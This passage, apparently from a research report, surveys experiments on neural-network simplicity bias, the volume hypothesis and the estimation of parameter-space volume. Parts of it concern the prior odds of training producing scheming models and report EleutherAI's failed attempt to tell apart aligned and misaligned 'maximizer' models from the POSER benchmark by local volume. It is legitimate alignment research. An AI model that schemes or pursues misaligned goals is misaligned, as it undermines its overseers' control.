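| 1 | About 1/1,500 |
| 0.8 | About 1/2 |
| 0.65 | About 70 |

If training picks among the functions that fit its data in proportion to P(f), a network with a slope of 1 will rarely make ten mistakes, while one with a slope of 0.65 will be far more likely to make ten than none. At the lower slope, each function with ten mistakes is still about two billion times less probable than the target, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is much higher.

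Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is at spread 1, so they have no corresponding measurements for slopes well above 1.

Predicting which class of functions a network will favour requires a very precise value for the slope. For functions of seven inputs, the slope must be correct to within about 0.01 to determine whether the simplest or the most complex functions have more total probability. Longer descriptions require even more precision. If two behaviours differ by 10,000 bits in description length, an error of 0.001 in the slope changes the odds between them by ten bits.

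The complexity measure also adds error. LZ complexity reached values as high as 179 for these 128-bit strings, although describing any one of them takes little more than 128 bits, so a slope of 1 per true bit is only about 0.72 per LZ bit. Treating LZ bits as true bits would overstate the odds across a 20-bit gap by a factor of about 50. The experiment is better evidence for the flat distribution over complexities than for any exact slope.

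### A simple function that never came up

Even a precise slope would give the wrong probabilities for some functions. Mingard and colleagues studied a function of five inputs whose 32 outputs repeat the pattern 1001 eight times. It outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal and ignores the other three. Despite this short description, it never appeared in 10⁸ draws from a network with the full simplicity bias. The networks also generalised relatively poorly when trained on half of its outputs.

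More data can compensate for a low prior. In the seven-input version, networks trained on 100 of the 128 answers learned the equivalent function well. They also learned parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd. With five inputs and half of the answers, the networks had done worse than chance on parity, so their bias was misleading. Predicting either function's prior from its complexity alone would not have shown that it was low.

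### What the components contribute

The tanh experiment changed the bias by changing the size of the weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many more designs and found that the preference for simplicity depends on particular components.

Their networks took two continuous inputs, so a network's function could be shown as a greyscale image with one point for each pair of input values. They drew random weights, computed the image, and measured its complexity in three ways. The first was the average frequency of the waves needed to build the image, which is higher for fine detail than for gradual shading. The second used polynomials instead of waves, and the third was LZ complexity. The three measures agreed closely.

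| Component or setting | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
| Similar smooth units (GELU, Swish, SELU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Number of units per layer | None |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
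| Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer | Pushes complexity to some of the lowest levels |
| Gating, which multiplies internal signals together | Raises complexity, even with ReLUs |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. They fixed its first layer to sine waves and left only the waves' strengths and offsets adjustable. With these set at random, the network produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient training worked as it does on other networks, but the network was practically useless at generalising.

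This makes simplicity bias a property of certain designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they match the simple patterns common in real data. If so, researchers have been selecting for this bias, and future designs might have a different bias if it worked better.

The complexity of the random networks also predicted what trained networks would learn. In one task, networks had to decide whether the sum of a list of whole numbers, divided by M, left a remainder in the lower half of the range. When M is smaller, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4 but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three versions once the researchers adjusted a multiplier in front of each unit, and the harder versions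 needed larger multipliers. Networks with other units failed at every setting, so matching the overall level of complexity is not enough.

A second task is closer to the problem of learned goals. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and in training both the digit and the colour predicted the correct answer. Networks with a strong bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Networks with a larger multiplier relied more on the digit, but beyond a certain point accuracy on the digit fell again. A small change in design affected which of two rules the network learned, even though both fit the training data equally well. In the tomato example, the developers might get a redness sorter or a softness sorter depending on the type of unit they chose.

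*Neural Redshift* measures how complex the functions of random networks tend to be, which is less informative than the probability of each function. Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity on its two-input grid, whereas in the experiments with seven binary inputs the probability was spread almost evenly over all complexities. These results do not conflict, because the two studies used different kinds of input and output. But a slope fitted to one kind of input may not hold for another, even with the same units.

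### Random transformers

Current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text can draw information directly from the others. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. Most of their inputs were strings of 20 bits. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits gives an answer for each of over a million possible inputs, so no sample would contain the same function twice unless the bias were extreme. They therefore measured average sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen input bit changes the answer. It is 0 for a constant function, about 0.5 for a function picked at random and 1 for parity.

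The experiments sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration. When the weights came from a wide uniform or bell-shaped distribution, the transformers had much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. With standard initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The LSTMs were also less sensitive than random functions in every case. Sensitivity is only a partial guide to description length, since parity is easy to describe but has the highest possible sensitivity.

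Teney and colleagues tested whether the effects of individual components carry over to transformers. They gave randomly initialised copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one random token (a word or word fragment) and had each copy generate 100 more. Across 1,000 sequences, the output was more compressible than random text would be. Replacing the standard units with ReLUs made the output simpler still, and tanh or sine units made it more complex, as in the small networks. Each network produced only one sequence from one prompt, so the experiment covers a tiny part of the function each network computes.

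A transformer's prior can differ greatly from one based on description length. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for long enough inputs, a random transformer has many zero-sensitivity strings with probability 1. These are inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has a short description but no such strings, so the parameter settings that compute it have zero total volume.

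The same is true of a function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Few functions are easier to describe, and its average sensitivity is also very low because all the other bits are irrelevant. Average sensitivity therefore would not have predicted this result either. In the perceptron, by contrast, functions that copy one input were the most probable among those that output 1 for half the inputs.

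The theorem covers an idealised case in which a single parameter setting handles strings of every length and keeps a minimum level of confidence in its answers. Layer normalisation must also lack the small constant that normally prevents division by zero; with that constant, a transformer can compute only constant functions under these conditions. The theorem therefore does not give P(f) for inputs of a fixed length. However, Kövér and colleagues report experiments in which random transformers are strongly skewed towards low sensitivity, and the skew persists after training.

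If the prior depends on components, the standard transformer's prior may suit some tasks better than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this with trained networks. They replaced two of the transformer's fixed mathematical functions with adjustable curves, fitted the curves to one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On simple algorithmic tasks such as addition, the new designs learned much faster, in some cases two to three times faster, and some also generalised better. Few of these benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer.

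On English text and computer code, the gains were small but consistent, and transferred much better between datasets. Ordinary transformers thus seem reasonably well suited to language but poorly suited to exact calculation. The study did not measure P(f), so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a change in the prior and how much from easier training. Still, replacing two small components changed what the networks learned easily, which makes it harder to treat "the transformer prior" as one fixed quantity.

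### How far counting can reach

Ten billion draws can detect functions with a probability down to about 2^(−33), and a billion draws a second for a year would extend that to about 2^(−55). The average function of seven inputs has a probability of 2^(−128), and each additional input doubles the exponent. Sampling can show that a strong bias exists and that it changes with the architecture, but even with more computing power, counting draws will not measure the probabilities of the functions that large models compute.

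Agents are even harder to study this way, because an agent's function has to turn a whole history of observations into actions that fit together over time in pursuit of a goal. None of these experiments looked for such behaviour in random networks, and the most common functions were ones like "always 0". Nobody has measured how often reward-seekers or schemers appear, even in a toy setting, so their frequencies can't be compared.

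The networks in these experiments also had no pretraining. Mingard and colleagues say that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces, beyond the simplicity bias present at initialisation.

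## Experiments that compare random sampling with gradient training

Sampling random networks can predict what a trained network will do only if gradient training finds each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling does. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by using both methods to produce networks that fit the data and comparing the results. Much of the debate concerns the volume hypothesis, which says that training finds solutions that generalise well mainly because those solutions fill more of parameter space. If the hypothesis is right, most of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, and the optimiser only has to reach a low error. The rival view is that gradient training has a strong bias of its own and regularly finds solutions that random sampling would almost never produce.

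### Probabilities of individual functions

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) made the most direct comparison. For a training set S, it estimated two probabilities for each function f. P_B(f | S) is the probability of f among random networks that fit S, which is the Bayesian posterior under the function prior. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that a network trained on S with SGD learns f.

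Real images allow too many labellings to compare, so the researchers defined a function by its outputs on 100 test images. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 examples from MNIST. About 10³⁰ functions were still possible on the 100 test images. The researchers trained the network a million times from different starting points and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random networks until some fitted all 10,000 examples would have taken far too long, so they estimated P_B with the infinite-width Gaussian process approximation.

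SGD and Gaussian process sampling mostly produced the same functions. Under either method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. Each had a probability many orders of magnitude above the average, and the two methods' values for it typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The probabilities also correlated well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves to first order like a Bayesian sampler, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

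This is good evidence for the functions that training finds often. For functions too rare to appear in a million runs, the researchers say they can only conjecture that P_SGD follows P_B. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. If so, a function's probability is close to a product of 100 numbers, each reflecting the difficulty of one image. Agreement on 913 functions may then show little more than that the same images are hard for both methods.

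Infinite-width approximations can also miss some of the functions that SGD finds. The same study tried one that imitates gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it never produced the functions that about a third of the SGD runs found.

### Guess and check with a few examples

Guess and check needs no such approximation, because it draws parameters at random until a network fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so the experiments used only two classes of image and between 2 and 32 examples. The network had more than 10,000 parameters and could fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so a good fit did not guarantee a good test score. Guess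 and check still reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, and Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues explain in *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the work, that they compared only networks with similar loss. Loss is the continuous measure of error that training minimises, and it can keep falling after a network has classified every example correctly. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guess-and-check networks have a higher loss. But the unrestricted comparison is the relevant one for predicting what training will produce, because for that we need to know what each method usually finds.

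Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the choice of initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Larger weights only rescale the outputs of these ReLU networks, which makes no difference to guess and check but a large difference to gradient training. Weights as large as those Chiang and colleagues used give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies its training examples correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training nearly stops.

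Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

Rescaling the weights leaves P(f) unchanged, yet it changed SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. So the function prior and the training data do not together determine what gradient training learns, at least with so few examples. Peleg and Hein also used guess and check to find networks that already fitted the training data perfectly, then trained them further with SGD. This improved their test accuracy in almost every case. In this setting, the solutions that SGD reaches occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

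### Larger training sets

Many functions fit sixteen examples, so the result might not hold with more data. Guess and check can't test this, because a network with no bias would need about 2⁶⁰⁰ draws to fit 600 yes-or-no labels. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a method from physics that treats the parameters as moving particles and estimates how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The entropy is the logarithm of that volume.

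Yang and colleagues applied the method to four tasks, with networks of up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the most common kind of network did at least as well as SGD-trained networks. They call this the high-entropy advantage, and it is the best experimental support for the idea that solutions that generalise well fill most of the volume. According to the journal version (2026), the advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it faded at a width of 1,000 units, which is narrower than large modern networks.

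The result is less helpful for predicting training from volume. If the typical fitting network outperforms the SGD-trained one, SGD is not sampling by volume either, because it is missing the largest region. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests a reason, based on grokking, in which networks fit their training data long before they generalise. A liquid that cools too quickly turns to glass because its molecules get stuck before they reach a more stable arrangement. On this account, gradient optimisers similarly "cool" a network's parameters too fast and trap the network in a solution that does not generalise, even though solutions that do generalise fill more of parameter space.

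Two networks that generalise equally well may respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a common gradient optimiser, on arithmetic with remainders. After both kinds had learned the task, the researchers trained them to memorise noisy new data. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. A function prior treats all parameter settings that compute the same function as equivalent, so it cannot predict such a difference, and this is a problem for any system that developers train in several stages.

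There is now a theoretical reason to expect random sampling to improve with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks uniformly among all the parameter settings of a large ReLU network that fit the data. They assume that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, also explains the data. The small network can sit inside the large one in a huge number of ways, because most of the large network's remaining weights can vary without affecting the output. Together these copies guarantee a certain volume of good solutions. Bad solutions have no such guarantee, and each new example eliminates more of them. For a large network of width W and depth D trained on n examples, the error is at most about

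w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep would be enough. The numerator is then 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. Random sampling could thus generalise with far fewer examples than weights. With 30 examples, however, the bound is far above 1 and says nothing. Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data in which an adversary has corrupted some of the labels. It applies only to random sampling, so gradient training could still find quite different solutions.

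### Measuring the density in binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues measured the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples from ten classes, using MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures.

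Every weight in these networks is either +1 or −1, so "volume" means a number of possible weight settings. The base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Changing weights at random would almost always produce a network that fits the data badly. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, corrects for this by steering the search away from combinations of A and Q that it has already visited often.

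1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old) / g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Moves to combinations that seem rare always succeed, and moves to combinations that seem common often fail.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, which starts at about 2.7, and add one to a tally of visits there.
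5. Once the tally is roughly equal for all combinations, clear it, replace the factor with its square root and carry on. Stop when the factor is barely above 1.

The final estimates are proportional to the true counts, because the visits can even out only when the estimates cancel the true differences in number. If one combination has a thousand times as many settings as another, its estimate must be a thousand times as large for the search to visit both equally often. To save time, Pakman and colleagues divided the range among several searches that ran in parallel and occasionally swapped networks. The longest runs still took almost a billion steps per search.

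Among the settings that fit every training example, the numbers fall off steeply on either side of one test accuracy. A random draw from these settings would almost certainly land near that peak, so the researchers take the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They then trained the same networks in two ways, with gradient descent on all the examples at once and with SGD. These are the test accuracies for the base network on MNIST:

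| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD | Gap between gradient descent and random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 points |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on two datasets, which gives 12 comparisons across the two training methods. In all 12, the gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture contributes relatively more as data accumulate, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

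That account of the dispute is plausible, but it settles less than a reader might conclude from the table. In 4 of the 12 comparisons, the gap widened again between 300 and 600 examples, though the accuracy of trained networks varied enough between runs that some of this widening could be chance. At 600 examples, the gaps still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points, and nobody has shown that they go to zero.

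An accuracy gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%, whether or not they are becoming more alike. The ratio of their error rates avoids this problem. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure the two methods diverged on MNIST and converged on Fashion-MNIST.

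The peaks also became narrower as the data increased, which makes a network ten points above the typical accuracy rarer. Trained networks might therefore have become less typical of the fitting volume even while the gap was closing. The measurements covered a window of only about ten points of test accuracy, which is too narrow to check this. For the base network on MNIST at 600 examples, for instance, gradient descent was 13.5 points above the peak.

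Pakman and colleagues say that their networks differ from typical ones in their binary weights and moderate size, and that they do not aim to model large-scale training. Extrapolating to larger networks also looks risky because the effect of size on random sampling has varied between studies. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examined matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. It proved that, in this setting, random sampling gets worse as the layers get wider and better as layers are added. Experiments on image classifiers gave different results.

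| Study | Setting | Effect of more width on random sampling | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Image classifiers, up to 32 examples | Little or none | Worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary image classifiers, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |

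In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD improved clearly with width, while the probability that a random network fits the data stayed the same. So if the success of wide networks is partly due to the optimiser, measurements of volume will not capture that part.

### The strong version and the basin version

Part of the disagreement comes from differences over what the volume hypothesis says. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate a strong version from more realistic ones. The strong version is that training samples parameters from the Bayesian posterior, so that the probability density of ending at parameters θ is proportional to

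ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the initial distribution and L is the loss. Two solutions with the same loss would then differ in probability only because of the initial distribution and the volume around them. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With the right settings, the distribution of the points it visits approximates a Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this requires the gradient noise, the random variation from using small batches, to be the same everywhere in parameter space and equally strong in every direction. SGD would then follow Langevin dynamics, a random process that samples from the posterior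 if it runs for long enough. According to Scherlis and Belrose, this would take unrealistically long for deep networks.

A quadratic loss shows why gradient descent without noise fails to sample from the posterior. Suppose the loss is L = ½(x² + 4y²), which curves four times as sharply along y as along x, and the starting points are spread equally widely in both directions. If this initial distribution is broad enough to have little effect on the posterior, the posterior is twice as wide along x as along y. Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks x in proportion to e^(−t) and y in proportion to e^(−4t), where t is training time. By t = 3, the distribution of networks is about 8,100 times as wide along x as along y.

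Adding noise of equal strength in both directions would fix this by making the distribution settle at the correct ratio of two to one. But in real networks, the noise is stronger in the more sharply curved directions. If its variance is four times as large along y, the distribution ends up equally wide in both directions, so the probability density no longer depends only on the loss.

These failures concern the distribution of networks around one low-loss region. The basin version of the hypothesis is compatible with them because it covers only which region training ends in. A region's basin is the whole area of parameter space from which training flows into it, and the probability of ending in a region is hypothesized to be proportional to the share of the initial distribution that its basin contains. Training could then distort probabilities within a basin by any amount without affecting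 the odds between basins.

Scherlis and Belrose also describe a weaker version that allows for some distortion between regions. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [D(A) / D(B)]

where V is a region's share of the initial distribution and D is the average factor by which training has changed the probability density there. Before training, D is 1 everywhere and only the volumes matter. Under the strong version, the second term would also be zero at the end of training for regions with equal loss. The weaker version requires only that the first term remain larger than the second.

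That requirement is too loose for calculating odds. If the volumes favour A by 30 bits and the densities favour B by 29, the weaker version is true, but the odds are only 2 to 1. Measuring the volumes alone would give odds of about a billion to one. The density term may also depend on the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, partly reverse the advantage the architecture gives simple functions.

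### What an accuracy gap means for odds

Most of these studies report average test accuracy, which is a poor guide to the odds between two particular functions. We can roughly relate the two by assuming that every test image is equally hard and that errors on different images are independent. With 600 examples, random sampling got 75% of MNIST images right, so its odds of a right answer on any one image were 3 to 1. Gradient descent got 88.5% right, which gives odds of 7.7 to 1. A function that makes no mistakes would then be about 59,000 times as likely as one that is wrong only on ten particular images under random sampling, and about 730 million times as likely under gradient descent. These ratios differ by a factor of about 12,000, or almost 14 bits, although the accuracies differ by only 13.5 percentage points.

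Small gaps per image add up in the same way. In the 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues, the average errors of 1.61% and 1.88% correspond to a difference of only about 0.23 bits per image. The difference would be about 2.3 bits for functions that differ on ten images, which is consistent with the close agreement they found, but about 230 bits for functions that differ on 1,000. Agreement on a test set of 100 images therefore doesn't show that the two methods give similar odds for functions that differ across a wide range of inputs, as the behaviour of systems with different goals might.

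Equal test accuracy would not show that random sampling and gradient training favour the same goals either. If the robot arm's training and test sets contain only soft red and firm green tomatoes, arms that sort by redness and arms that sort by softness both score 100%. Random sampling could favour redness by four to one and gradient training could favour softness by four to one, yet their test scores would be identical. To detect the difference, someone would have to train many arms, randomly sample many others that fit the same data, and test all of them on soft green tomatoes. Only the 2020 study counted individual functions, and its test images came from the same collection as its training images.

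None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. They all used a fixed set of examples with known answers, so "fits the data" meant the same thing for a random network as for a trained one. In reinforcement learning, the system's own behaviour determines which situations it meets and which rewards it gets. Guess and check would draw random agents until one scored high enough, whereas gradient training reinforces only what an agent has tried. The agreement on fixed examples may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

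## Estimating parameter volume around trained networks

Pakman and colleagues could survey the parameter space of small networks with two-valued weights, but such a survey is infeasible for language models, which have millions or billions of continuous weights. Researchers can instead start from a trained network and measure its local volume, the share of the initial parameter distribution taken up by nearby networks that behave almost as it does. The ratio of two networks' local volumes would give the relative odds of a random draw landing in each neighbourhood and, if the volume hypothesis is right, roughly the odds of training ending there.

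### Measuring outwards from one network

Scherlis and Belrose define "almost" with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained network gives each possible output y a probability p(y) and an altered network gives it q(y), the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the trained network gives two possible next words 50% each, and an altered network gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, which is the tolerance in most of the experiments. The method averages the divergence over a sample of inputs, so changes in rare behaviour hardly affect the result. The divergence can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and it is exactly zero for the trained network itself.

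The basic estimate takes four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 0.01 nats.
2. Pick a random direction in parameter space and move away from the trained network in a straight line. Find the distance r at which the average divergence reaches the tolerance.
3. Add up the initial probability along the line from the trained network to r. Points further out get more weight, because a larger sphere has more surface.
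4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

In symbols, for a network with n parameters θ,

V = S × average over directions u of ∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ + tu) t^(n−1) dt

where ρ is the initial distribution and S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The initial distribution has to be part of the calculation because some directions have no effect at all. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Without ρ, the volume would be infinite.

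This procedure measures only part of the set of parameters that compute nearly the same function. It includes a point only if the straight line from the trained network to that point stays within the tolerance. It also leaves out distant copies of the network, which exist because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function. A layer of 1,000 hidden units has about 10²⁵⁶⁸ orderings. Two networks of the same design will usually have the same number of copies, so leaving them out should not affect a comparison between the two.

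### Flat directions that random lines miss

The basic estimate is nearly always far too small because the region extends much farther in some directions than in others. Suppose it extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go, so nearly every line reaches the boundary at about 1.4 units. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2 units. A typical line therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10³⁵² with 1,000 parameters, and by about 11 million orders of magnitude with 31 million parameters.

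The average over all directions would be correct, but almost all of it comes from the extremely rare directions that lie along the long axes, so sampling a few thousand more directions does not help.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample random directions in a way that favours those that seem flat, then divide each result by a factor that compensates for this preference. For large networks, they find flat directions using statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps about the size of each parameter's past gradients. This method leaves the long-run average unchanged. The chance that an estimate is too large by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so each estimate is a reliable lower bound, and the choice of favoured directions that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate.

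On a network of 4,810 parameters, correcting with the Adam statistics gave a much larger estimate than using no correction. The full matrix of curvatures, which should describe the region's shape better, gave almost no improvement. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it. A better correction might therefore raise the estimates again by an unknown amount.

### Results for three networks

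Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it from the initial distribution is about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. In bits, this is about 1.2 billion, while storing 31 million parameters at 32 bits each takes only about one billion. So either the estimate is much too low, or training has moved many weights to values that were very improbable at initialisation.

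Pythia's local volume fell steeply early in training and then shrank smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted a decrease, because a network that has learned more should take more information to specify.

They also compared two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million parameters. One was trained normally. The other, a "poisoned" network, had an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images, so it fitted its training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but at around 30,000 steps it began to do much worse on new images and its volume dropped below the ordinary network's. The final difference in volume was also visible on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

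These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they are evidence only about which of two volumes is larger, and only when the difference is large. Scherlis and Belrose say it is "still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth". They suggest checking the estimates against a slower method that samples the region instead of drawing lines through it.

### Errors in the exponent

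An error of 0.1% in Pythia's exponent is 360,000 orders of magnitude, or about 1.2 million bits. The differences in probability that matter for goals are much smaller. Ten bits against scheming, for example, is only three orders of magnitude. Estimating one network's probability to within a factor of ten would require an exponent accurate to about one part in 360 million.

Two such estimates can give meaningful odds only if their errors cancel. They would cancel if the two regions had the same shape, since both estimates would then be too small by the same factor. But if the errors differed by even a millionth of an order of magnitude per parameter, the odds would be wrong by a factor of 10³¹. For odds correct to within ten bits, the errors would have to match to about a ten-millionth of an order of magnitude per parameter. Differences in shape between the regions around two networks with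 different goals might well cause a larger mismatch than that, and larger models require an even closer match.

The choice of tolerance causes a similar problem. Pythia's estimated volume was roughly proportional to the tolerance to the power n/2, so tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 nats shrinks the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. This factor cancels if both networks follow exactly the same power law, but if one of them departed from it even slightly, the difference would dominate the odds.

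Even exact volumes would not account for how training redistributes probability between regions. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given final behaviour. That set's share of the initial distribution would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. This would remove the need for the volume hypothesis, but the measurement would have the same precision problem.

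### Tests on misaligned models and on architectures

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later used it to compare language models with different objectives. The models came from POSER, a benchmark of models trained to be aligned or misaligned. The aligned ones included a "truth-teller" and a "genie", and the misaligned ones were various "maximizers". The team expected small changes to the weights to alter behaviour more in a model that strategises, which would make its local volume smaller.

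When the researchers perturbed the models' weights, the misaligned models instead changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to tell the two groups apart reliably. When they applied large perturbations to the models' internal signals, the misaligned models changed more. The researchers also tried to use local volume to identify inputs on which a model was behaving abnormally. It ranked an abnormal input above a normal one 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The best method based on internal signals did so 76% of the time.

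EleutherAI separately tested whether local volume could predict how different architectures learn. *Neural Redshift* suggested that deeper networks and larger weights should give more complex functions, and hence smaller volumes, but EleutherAI did not find this pattern. It then trained networks on modular addition. Networks with ReLU and GELU units had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks learned to generalise. After these failures, the group said it had no current plans to continue working on local volume.

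The POSER comparison is the closest anyone has come to measuring the volumes of language models with different goals. Its failure is evidence against using local volume to detect misalignment, but it doesn't show that aligned and misaligned models are equally probable. The estimates are too noisy to detect a difference of ten bits, which would matter greatly for the prior.

### The local learning coefficient

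A second approach measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

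The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a parameter setting within the tolerance takes λ more bits.

Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, and its excess loss is u² + v². The region where this is at most ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is instead (u + v)², an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In general, each independent direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes ½ to λ, a direction in which it rises as a fourth power contributes ¼, and a direction with no effect contributes nothing. For a network with d parameters, λ is d/2 if the data determine every parameter, and can be much lower if they do not.

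The coefficient matters for odds because a Bayesian learner tolerates less and less error as data accumulate. After n data points, it weights each parameter setting by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight, so the surviving volume is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). For two regions A and B, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the resulting odds as

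ln [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

When the losses are equal, a coefficient lower by 1 gives odds of about n to 1. With a million data points, the odds are about a million to one, or 20 bits.

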